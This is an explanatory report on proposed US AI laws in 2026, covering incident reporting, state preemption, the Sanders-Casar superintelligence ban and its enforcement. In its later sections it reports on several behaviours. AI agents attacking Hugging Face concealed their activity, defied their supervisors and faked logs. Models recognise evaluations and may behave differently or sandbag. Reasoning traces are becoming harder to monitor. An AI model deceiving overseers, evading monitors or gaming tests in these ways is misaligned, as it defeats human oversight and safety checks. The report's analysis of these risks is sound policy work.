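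But the three-year limit was removed in July, so the bill no longer sets a date on which states would regain their powers in those areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the provision targets. If California's lawmakers adopted the November proposal for a 48-hour deadline, the state could not enforce it under the bill.

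The bill could also create a gap in reporting. It would apparently displace state laws on the day it became law, because it sets no later date for doing so, but Commerce would have up to 180 days to set up a system for receiving reports. If a thief copied a model's weights in the meantime, the developer might not have to tell the state or federal government unless someone's life was in danger. Congress could easily prevent this by keeping state duties in force until the federal ones begin.

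Another gap would affect smaller developers. The provision bars states from requiring incident reports from any AI developer in these areas, while the federal duty covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a developer trained a dangerous hacking model with less computing power, neither state law nor the federal bill would require it to report a safety incident.

Trahan's November outline would instead make federal law a minimum that states could exceed. California could then enforce a 48-hour deadline alongside a 72-hour federal one. Companies would have to keep track of the differences, but states could still set stronger rules if the federal regulator were weak or slow. The outline conflicts with the national standard that Trahan and Obernolte proposed in July.

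The AI industry drafted its own bill in October. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, it would override some state laws and stop the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, objected that the bill was the only federal one Anthropic had supported, and that it included none of the sensible measures Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for in his essays.

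On 30 November Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests backed by the power to block unsafe models, and "employee-like access" for evaluators. He said states should be largely free to adopt stronger protections. That is much closer to Trahan's revision than to the industry draft. Bullock predicted that Anthropic would still oppose strong safety laws, and suggested that legislators write the bill Amodei described and see whether the company supported it.

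### Why the sponsors stop short of a ban

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to reduce the danger from AI without giving up the technology. In a statement quoted by FedScoop, Trahan said the June draft was meant to address AI's threats "without smothering American innovation". Obernolte has described the July bill in similar terms and stresses that it focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models. On this view, a ban would also stop useful work by companies that could show their models were safe.

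Competition with China is another reason. Houchin fears that heavy regulation would help China overtake the United States. Liccardo hears the same argument from opponents of safety rules but draws a different conclusion. According to Saxena, Liccardo plans a bill to let American laboratories and universities work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety measures and ways to verify them.

Liccardo says Congress could act quickly on disclosure, transparency and auditing because both large developers and safety advocates already support them. Trahan wants a law in place before the next major incident. A reporting law that passes in 2027 could do more good than a stronger bill that never passes, as long as supporters don't treat it as the final step.

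Sanders and Casar think this caution misjudges the danger. Common Dreams quotes Sanders comparing AI development to a car speeding toward a cliff, whose driver should brake, not just slow down. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to Amodei's plan because they think nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so examining models one at a time could give companies a stamp of approval while dangerous work continued. Their objection would also apply to the FRONTIER Act's evaluators.

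### The complaint that review burdens innovation

Opponents of regulation think even these bills go too far. The libertarian magazine Reason argues that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make developers spend time and money on precautions instead of on maintaining America's lead. It quotes Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, who calls the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". King, of the same think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act, so even people who worry about innovation distinguish between the two bills.

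Delays would probably cost developers more than paperwork. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If audits, evaluators and extra staff cost it $50 million a year, that would be about 1.5% of its annual AI spending. But if a government test delayed a model that would have earned $500 million a month, the developer would lose $1 billion in revenue over two months.

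The objection is therefore much stronger against approval before deployment than against the FRONTIER Act's routine duties, which would not make a developer wait for permission to release a model. But if Larch is released on schedule, its evaluator might not identify a serious weakness until customers are already using it.

Fixed costs could hurt smaller developers more, which is a good reason for the bill's tiers. A company in the lowest tier would not need a yearly auditor or a licensed evaluator. In *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), the Los Angeles Times expected neither safety advocates nor big technology companies to be entirely happy with the bill, but called it the strongest and most comprehensive federal proposal so far.

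### The prospects in Congress

In September, Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Saxena reports that Obernolte told a conference that month that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act. He thought Congress could combine it with 11 related bills that the House Science Committee had already approved and vote on the package in December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

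Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will still need Republican votes. Their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

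Disagreement over state laws makes those votes harder to find. Obernolte and Houchin want a national standard, but in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, calls overriding state laws a "non-starter". Trahan's federal minimum might attract Republicans like Roy who want to protect states' powers, but it might also lose companies and legislators who accepted federal duties mainly to avoid state ones.

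Trump may be less hostile to a narrow bill than his public remarks suggest. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies. But Charlie Bullock saw a remarkable shift after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, with senior officials even raising the possibility of mandatory review like the Food and Drug Administration's. The administration instead adopted voluntary testing.

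Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. That framework covers child protection, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI. Democrats could offer Trump some of those provisions in exchange for incident reports and audits, though Daniels warned that they might struggle to persuade their own voters that the result went far enough.

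Public opinion gives both parties a reason to negotiate. Hendrix cites a survey from earlier in 2026 in which 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Cruz said in the story carried by WFTV that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress. Purser told the Associated Press in December that she saw "real dealmaking potential".

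## What would a ban on superintelligence forbid, and would it work?

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) would take some decisions away from evaluators and agencies. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily stop work on the most capable models that companies are building now. The permanent ban depends on what a model can do, while the pause depends on how much computing power was used to train it, so a legislator could support one without the other.

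Neither bill has become law. The Standard reports that the Senate version went to the Commerce Committee and the House version to the Oversight Committee.

### What the permanent ban covers

The Sanders-Casar bill would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute artificial superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The sponsors' announcement of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines an AI system as superintelligent if it "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or if it is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A system could meet the second criterion even if it was poor at law and literature.

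The first description from the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, was broader. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that equaled office workers at a hundred tasks but beat them at only ten might have met that definition, but it would probably not meet the later one.

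The ban would also apply to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", abilities that might lead to superintelligence or show that it was close. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three examples: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced models without human input. Such self-improvement matters for safety, and it could also make the ban harder to enforce. Suppose people need six months to build each new model, but a model can build its successor in one month. An official who inspected twice a year might find the sixth generation without having seen the first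 five.

Larch probably isn't superintelligent, but the bill's other rules could affect it. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and the sponsors give unauthorized cyberattacks as an example. Larch broke into the replica power network because its testers told it to, so its developer could argue that the attack was authorized. But if the rule covered any model capable of such an attack, the developer would have to remove that ability. This would probably make Larch worse at finding flaws for power companies to fix, because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills.

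### What the pause covers

The pause would apply to "advanced" systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure, but a developer whose system exceeds it may keep working. Running 10,000 specialized chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

Nobody knows how long the pause would last, because it would end only when the new department had its staff and safety rules. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027 and the department needed as long as CISA has already spent on its cyber-reporting rule, the pause would last past the middle of 2031.

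The president would have a lot of influence over how long the pause lasted. An administration that wanted AI development to resume could staff the department quickly and adopt weak rules. One that neglected the department would prolong the pause, whatever it thought of AI.

| | Permanent ban | Temporary pause | Approval after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Superintelligence, and systems with precursor characteristics | Systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Advanced systems |
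| What decides coverage | The system's abilities | Computing power used in training | Mainly computing power |
| What companies may not do | Develop, deploy, acquire or distribute the system | Train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one | Develop or deploy without permission |
| When it ends | If Congress repeals it | When the department has its staff and rules | If Congress repeals it |

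### The new department and the penalties

Once the pause ended, the Department of Artificial Intelligence would run a licensing system. A company that wanted to build a successor to Larch would submit a plan before development and seek final approval before releasing the model to the public. The department could refuse a dangerous plan before the model existed, and if it approved the plan, it could review the model again once it had test results. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department.

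The department would keep monitoring a model after approving it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built.

The bill's penalties are much heavier than a $1 million fine. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes a "corporate death penalty", a legal action to dissolve a company, cancel its charter and end its business permanently. A company could also forfeit assets and intellectual property tied to a violation. Certain decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who acted recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years, and other people could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. The sponsors compare the prison terms to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear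 weapons.

Recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious risk. A manager whose model unexpectedly exceeded the ban's limit after careful testing would have a reasonable defense, but one who had canceled the tests for fear of the result would be much harder to defend.

### The case for a ban

Supporters worry most about irreversible harm. Sanders has compared the possible scale with the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic, but these comparisons don't capture the risk that the harm would be permanent. After Chernobyl, people could evacuate the area and change how they ran reactors. If a superintelligent system took power away from people, they might have no way to get it back. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from crashes, but that method only works if people can still change the rules afterward.

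Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. In a statement carried by the Los Angeles Times, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, wrote that the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also supports the bill, though he thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. His position makes sense if people can wait for the benefits but could never recover from the worst outcome.

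Supporters also say that nobody can yet show how to control such a system. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who founded modern AI, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). The burden of proof would fall on developers rather than their critics.

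The attack on Hugging Face made this argument more persuasive. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. If OpenAI could not contain those agents, there is reason to doubt it could contain much more capable ones. OpenAI did miss several warnings, though, and better monitoring might have stopped the attack. But monitoring works only while people can understand what a model is doing. A model smarter than its testers might also recognize a test and behave well until its release, so good test results would not be very reassuring.

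A third argument is about who gets to accept the risk. Roll Call quotes Casar complaining that relying on companies' voluntary commitments, based on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". Suppose a company's directors think that building superintelligence has a 90% chance of making them very rich and a 10% chance of killing everyone. They expect a rival to take the same gamble if they don't. Stopping would cost them the fortune without removing the danger, so they may go ahead even though they would prefer that nobody did. Everyone outside the company faces the same 10% risk without any say.

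Voluntary restraint has a poor record. In March 2023, an open letter asked every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The companies carried on and no government intervened. In September 2026, Sanders's office complained that leading developers had promised to pause if their technology became hard to operate safely, but had taken no meaningful steps to do so. The complaint was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had held back its largest planned training run in August, although OpenAI alone decided how long to wait.

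Finally, supporters think officials would find a clear line easier to hold than a series of individual judgments. Suppose each new model is 10% more dangerous than the last. Reviewers who compare each model with its predecessor may approve every one, because each increase looks small. After ten releases, the danger is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. Officials enforcing a ban only have to decide whether a model has crossed the line. They don't have to weigh each increase against its benefits or resist a company's argument that it has already spent billions.

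### Recognizing superintelligence

That advantage disappears if nobody can tell which systems the ban covers. Suppose officials test Larch's successor in 20 fields. It outperforms the average adult in 17, a typical professional in nine and the world's best experts in two. It therefore exceeds human performance "across most domains" when compared with the average adult, but not when compared with professionals or the best experts.

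The result also depends on how officials divide up the fields. If computing is one of the nine in which the model beats professionals, and officials split it into four (programming, hacking, chip design and data analysis), the same model might now beat professionals in 12 fields out of 23 and count as superintelligent.

The second test in the definition is even harder to apply, because officials can't let a model try to overthrow the government to see whether it succeeds. They would have to judge from whether it can do narrower things, such as hack, deceive people, raise money and copy itself to other computers. Experts could look at the same results and disagree about what the model could do by combining these abilities.

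Congress could also draw on the definition in the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill. According to CongressDocket, a site that summarizes bills, that definition includes long-term autonomous operation along with superhuman cognitive performance. It would leave out a system that answered questions brilliantly but did nothing by itself. Such a system might not stay outside the definition, because a customer could connect it to software that let it act.

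Supporters can reply that the precursor rules would let officials step in earlier, based on abilities they can test, so the law doesn't need to identify superintelligence at the last moment. Drunk-driving laws work similarly. The danger is bad driving, but police measure blood alcohol because it is easier to measure and they can do it before a crash.

This is a good answer, but Congress would have to define the precursors precisely. Without a test of severity, "deceive humans" could cover the agents that faked their activity logs in July, some of which ran on a model OpenAI was already selling. "Modify its own functions" might cover a programming agent that changes a setting in its own software. Congress could instead name tests and set the passing marks low enough to allow for errors. Developers would then know in advance what they could not build, although some might train their models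 to do badly on those tests.

### Models already in use

The pause has a clearer threshold, but it covers a lot of existing technology. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that wanted to build a new model on that scale in 2027 would have to wait.

Models already on the market could apparently stay there, but their developers could not modify or fine-tune them. Suppose the pause began a month after Larch's release, and a user then found wording that got past its filter. The developer could not retrain Larch to refuse such requests, but it might be able to update the filter if officials treated it as a separate program. A hospital that had planned to fine-tune a covered model on its own records would have to wait.

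A supporter could answer that a low threshold is safer when nobody knows which model will turn out to be dangerous. The secretary of the new department could also adjust the threshold every year. But that couldn't happen until a secretary took office, and companies would most need sensible rules in the early months of the pause.

An exception for safety repairs would solve much of this problem. It would need limits, because almost any training can make a model safer in some respect, so a company could call a general upgrade a repair. Congress might allow changes only if the developer showed with before-and-after tests that the model had gained no dangerous ability.

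### Rivals abroad

President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Some Democrats also fear losing a race with China. In March, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called a moratorium "idiocy" because China would move faster. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

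Supporters of a ban reply that winning the race is worthless if the winner can't control what it has built, because an uncontrollable American system would be just as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether developers could control superintelligence. If they have a good chance of controlling it, a country that stops could end up at the mercy of one that didn't, but if they have almost no chance, the race only determines which country's system escapes control first.

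Even on the second view, a ban in one country leaves much of the danger in place. If American companies would build superintelligence in five years and Chinese companies in eight, an American ban would delay it by three years, and it would then be built in a country where the American government has less influence. The delay might be longer, because foreign developers learn from American research and use chips that American companies design. It might be shorter if American researchers moved abroad.

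Those years would be most useful if governments spent them reaching an agreement. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with China's president, Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna of California wanted the two leaders to agree on "basic inspections and safety standards". *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a similar bill in Britain.

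But presidents conduct treaty negotiations, and President Trump opposes the treaty's purpose. He told the UN that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", Common Dreams reports. Even if Congress required him to pursue an agreement, it could not make him try hard to reach one.

Congress could also put pressure on other countries. In March, Sanders proposed a moratorium on building large AI data centers. His bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to Congress.wiki's summary. This would give countries that want American chips a reason to adopt their own limits, but it would also encourage some to develop their own chips.

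### The benefits people would lose

Casar has said he is excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", and that the bill would not pause all AI systems. A company could still train a specialized model to predict how a drug binds to a protein if the training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations and the model had no banned characteristics. But scientists also use general models to read papers, write programs and plan experiments, and the pause would delay better versions of those models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

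Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much it reduces the danger. Suppose superintelligence would save a million lives a year by finding new treatments. If it were delayed by ten years, 10 million more people would die. But if the delay reduced the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million of the world's roughly eight billion people. On these numbers, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces that chance by more than 0.125 percentage points.

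A permanent ban is harder to justify in this way because the losses keep growing. After 80 years, 80 million people would have died without the treatments the ban prevented, as many as the ban was expected to save. The estimated harm from extinction would be far higher if it included future generations, and the estimated harm from waiting would be higher if the expected medical benefits were larger.

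Nobody knows the real numbers, but the calculation is a reason to prefer the kind of prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence, which could end if scientists agreed that development was safe and the public supported it. Under the Act, Congress would have to pass a new law to lift the ban even if both conditions were met. Supporters of the Act might welcome that obstacle, since companies would have a strong interest in claiming that scientists had agreed.

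### More efficient training

Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. If the amount needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take a tenth as many in a little over three years. The 10,000 chips that need 29 days to train it today could then do it in about three days, or 1,000 chips could do it in 29. The original threshold would no longer cover the model, even though it would be just as dangerous.

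The secretary's yearly adjustment is meant to deal with this, but each lower threshold covers more companies and eventually universities, many of them doing harmless work. Officials would have to watch many more sites, which would be much easier to hide. A training threshold also misses improvements made after training, such as giving a model better tools or more time to work on each problem.

The permanent ban doesn't depend on computing power, so it would still apply to a superintelligent system trained on a small cluster, but officials would find that system harder to detect. Limits on computing power are therefore most useful while dangerous models still need large data centers. A ban that relied on those limits would need other means of detection as training came to require less computing power.

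### What enforcement would need

To enforce a ban on superintelligence, officials would have to know where the large clusters of chips are and what companies are doing with them. Sanders's March bill (U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026)) offers a model for locating the clusters. According to Congress.wiki, the Energy Department would publish detailed quarterly reports on each AI data center and could use inspections and subpoenas to check the information. Officials would also need reports on each large training run, including its purpose, starting date and computing power.

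Occasional inspections would not be enough to enforce a ban. Suppose a company says that its 10,000 chips are answering customers' questions but secretly uses them for 29 days to train a forbidden model. An inspector who visits on one random day in the year has about an 8% chance of arriving during the run. Twelve visits on random days would raise the chance to about 63%. Officials could do better by requiring logs that the company couldn't alter and comparing them with the site's electricity use and network traffic.

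Inspectors would also have to examine models in internal use. A company might train a model within the rules, then make it far more capable by connecting it to other systems. Incident reports could alert officials to this. If Larch began improving its own software without instructions, the department would learn from a report which model to inspect and which records to ask for.

The penalties could make companies less candid in those reports. A company that accidentally exceeded the ban's threshold might face dissolution if it told officials, so its staff would be tempted to repeat the test until the model scored lower. Congress could reduce this temptation by protecting companies that take proper care, stop work at once and report the result within a day.

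Destroying a forbidden system would be difficult too. A trained model is a set of computer files, and nothing goes missing when an engineer copies them. Officials could watch a company delete a model from one data center without knowing whether another copy existed elsewhere. They would need records of every copy made since the start of training, including any attempts by the model to copy itself.

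### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a prohibition can fail when nobody checks whether countries obey it. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

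The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons program. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to do civilian research and production. The program employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had ended its offensive program in 1969, but the treaty gave neither side a way to verify the other's compliance.

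Evidence appeared in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a weapons plant but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the scale of the program. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, and two years later a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

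Most countries appear to have obeyed the treaty, and few governments now defend biological weapons openly. But it failed to stop one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents from violating it. Negotiators later spent years on a plan for declarations and inspections. The United States rejected the plan in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch violators and feared that they would expose commercial secrets.

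AI developers would raise the same concern about secrets. Inspectors would also face a similar technical problem, because a data center can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, just as a fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. For now, large training runs are probably easier to detect than a biological weapons laboratory because they need thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. That advantage will shrink if training comes to need far fewer chips and much less electricity.

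Inspections don't guarantee compliance either. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and Syria joined it in 2013, but international investigators later found that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons. That finding gave other governments grounds to respond. With superintelligence, a finding that came several years after the violation might be useless.

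## Can reports give warning early enough to make a ban unnecessary?

A ban would stop a company from building a dangerous system whether or not anyone had seen it misbehave. Reporting depends on people noticing a problem, telling officials and acting before a worse version causes a disaster. Reports can therefore make a ban unnecessary only for dangers that give some warning, and only if people respond quickly and well.

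### The case for reporting first

Legislators who write detailed rules early may regulate the wrong things. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model, so California would have had to pass another bill to cover it.

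Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on their ability to regulate later. Reporting is a large part of this plan because it places little burden on companies. They estimate that a federal reporting rule, proposed under President Biden and later abandoned, would have required about five companies each to send one email every few months. Officials would learn how to handle sensitive information and judge what it means. Hiring experts and setting up secure channels takes years, so a government that waited for proof of danger might be unable to enforce a ban.

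Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 for similar reasons. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take. A law written then might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. Incident reports would supply the evidence for narrower laws later.

By June 2026 Amodei thought that stage was over. He described the risks as "clearly here", worried that governments' first responses were at least a year behind the technology, and asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. He still opposes a ban. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

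Reporting first also makes sense if early failures tend to be small. The visa applications, for example, hurt nobody, and most of them came long before the attack on Hugging Face. Correcting a small failure is usually cheap, and companies can keep selling useful models while they do it. But people often recognize a small failure as a warning only after the disaster, and nobody has enough experience of AI catastrophes to know how many would be preceded by a warning.

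### Four conditions for a useful warning

The share of catastrophes that reporting would avert is the product of four chances. Each one assumes that the previous step has happened:

- a smaller event, or precursor, occurs before the catastrophe;
- the developer detects it;
- the developer reports it in time;
- the report leads to effective action.

Suppose these chances are 80%, 70%, 80% and 50%. Reporting would then prevent 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 22%, of catastrophes, even though each step is at least as likely to succeed as to fail.

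| What changes | Calculation | Share averted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 22% |
| Developers report every precursor they detect in time | 0.8 × 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 | 28% |
| Developers detect 95% of precursors | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 30% |
| 90% of timely reports lead to effective action | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 40% |
| Detection, reporting and action never fail | 0.8 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 80% |

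In this example, a law that made every company report on time would avert only six more catastrophes in 100, while better use of the reports would avert 18 more. Even a perfect system would miss the 20% of catastrophes that have no precursor. A supporter of a ban may think the true figure is much higher for superintelligence.

Several precursors would give officials more chances to act. If three occurred before a catastrophe, and each had an independent 28% chance (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5) of leading to effective action, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.72³, or about 63%. If 80% of catastrophes had three such precursors, reporting would avert about half of all catastrophes. But the failures probably wouldn't be independent. A company whose monitors missed the first event would likely miss the next two for the same reason, and officials who dismissed one report might dismiss a similar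 one.

### Whether developers can see the warning

Developers test AI models for early signs of danger, but the models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of ordinary use and asked which were which. Shown one of each, a model would pick out the test roughly 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

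The experiment measured what models can do when asked, but other work suggests that some models also respond differently to tests without being asked to. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a model's internal activity that showed signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in one programming benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations.

If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the first sign of danger to report may come from customers' use. The evidence that models behave this way is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models as controllers of simulated robots. For one model, 24% of the runs in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test were unsafe, compared with 39% of its other runs. Two more models showed a difference in the same direction, but the paper found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one run, a model's reasoning mentioned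 that refusing might be the correct response to the test, but the model carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise cites a study in which models' statements about being in a test had little effect on their behavior. But it also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment, meaning whether its behavior matched its developer's intentions, because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. A risk report on that model would have had a gap on one of the questions officials most needed answered.

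Developers can't solve the problem by counting the runs in which a model mentions a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned one in its experiments, and warns that such remarks give only a lower bound on how often models recognize a test, because a model may recognize one without mentioning it.

Reasoning traces are another source of warning. According to research summarized in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), most current frontier models are fairly easy to monitor this way, though not perfectly. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the traces of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack. Astra has more control over what its trace contains and is less likely to include incriminating details.

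OpenAI adds that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. If both findings hold in everyday use, OpenAI will have fewer incidents to report and will find it harder to detect those that occur. A year with few reports could then mean that the model was safer or that more incidents went undetected.

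Some experts worry more that the new design OpenAI used in Astra will set a precedent, and that rivals will extend it until people cannot read a model's reasoning at all (Fortune, 2026).

Even a readable reasoning trace may not give warning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested a monitor on models' reasoning about software security flaws. Although the monitor had the reference answer, it did no better than always guessing the more common result. A developer that tells officials it reads every trace should therefore also tell them how often its monitor catches the behavior in question.

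Monitors that depend on reasoning traces may become less effective. Developers also have other evidence, including network traffic, access logs and damage to other people's systems, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face left signs of all three. But if the chance of detection in the example fell from 70% to 40%, reporting would avert about 13% of catastrophes instead of 22%. Even if 90% of timely reports then led to effective action, the share would rise only to 23%, barely making up for the worse detection.

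### Whether the warning arrives in time

If a developer takes 60 days to detect an incident, uses all 15 days that California allows for reporting it, and waits 60 days for officials to review the report, the whole process takes 135 days. Sixty days is a reasonable guess for detection, since Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false police tip.

Models may improve a great deal in that time. In 2026 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimated that the length of tasks leading models can complete was doubling roughly every four months. Researchers measure a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. At that rate, if the model in the incident could complete a ten-hour task, newer models might complete one of more than 21 hours by the time officials finished their review at the end of the 135 days.

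| Stage | Slow process | Faster process |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 days | 10 days |
| Report | 15 days | 3 days |
| Review | 60 days | 20 days |
| Total | 135 days | 33 days |
| Growth in task length, if it doubles every four months | About 115% | About 21% |

Legislators have argued a lot about the reporting deadline, but cutting it from 15 days to three saves only 12 of the 135 days. Monitoring and review take most of the time, so more engineers to search the logs and more officials who understand them would probably save more days.

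A waiting period could also help. In November, Amodei suggested that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced successors. Officials could complete the faster process before the wait ended if the incident happened in the first few weeks. The slower process would finish at least 45 days after the wait ended. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, thinks the waiting periods are too short. In Common Dreams, he objects that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

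Task length is a poor measure of danger, however. The tests come largely from software work, and the result depends on the success rate researchers require of a model. METR, which created the measure, warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours. The trend may also slow down or speed up.

Danger may not grow in proportion to task length either. A model that can work for twice as long may be no more dangerous if it still can't leave a sealed computer, but it may be far more than twice as dangerous if it can now finish an attack on a power grid that its predecessor had to abandon halfway. The comparison still shows that officials may be reviewing one model while companies are already using a more capable one.

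Companies could make a given delay less dangerous by developing new models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, and wanted companies to slow down so that risk prevention had time to catch up. If task length doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow by about 47% rather than 115% in 135 days.

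### A warning that nobody passed on

Even a prompt report can fail to prevent an accident. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped, but a gauge showed the water level rising in one part of the system. The operators apparently trusted the gauge and interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding water. After about 20 minutes, they closed a backup valve. The plant was running at only 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

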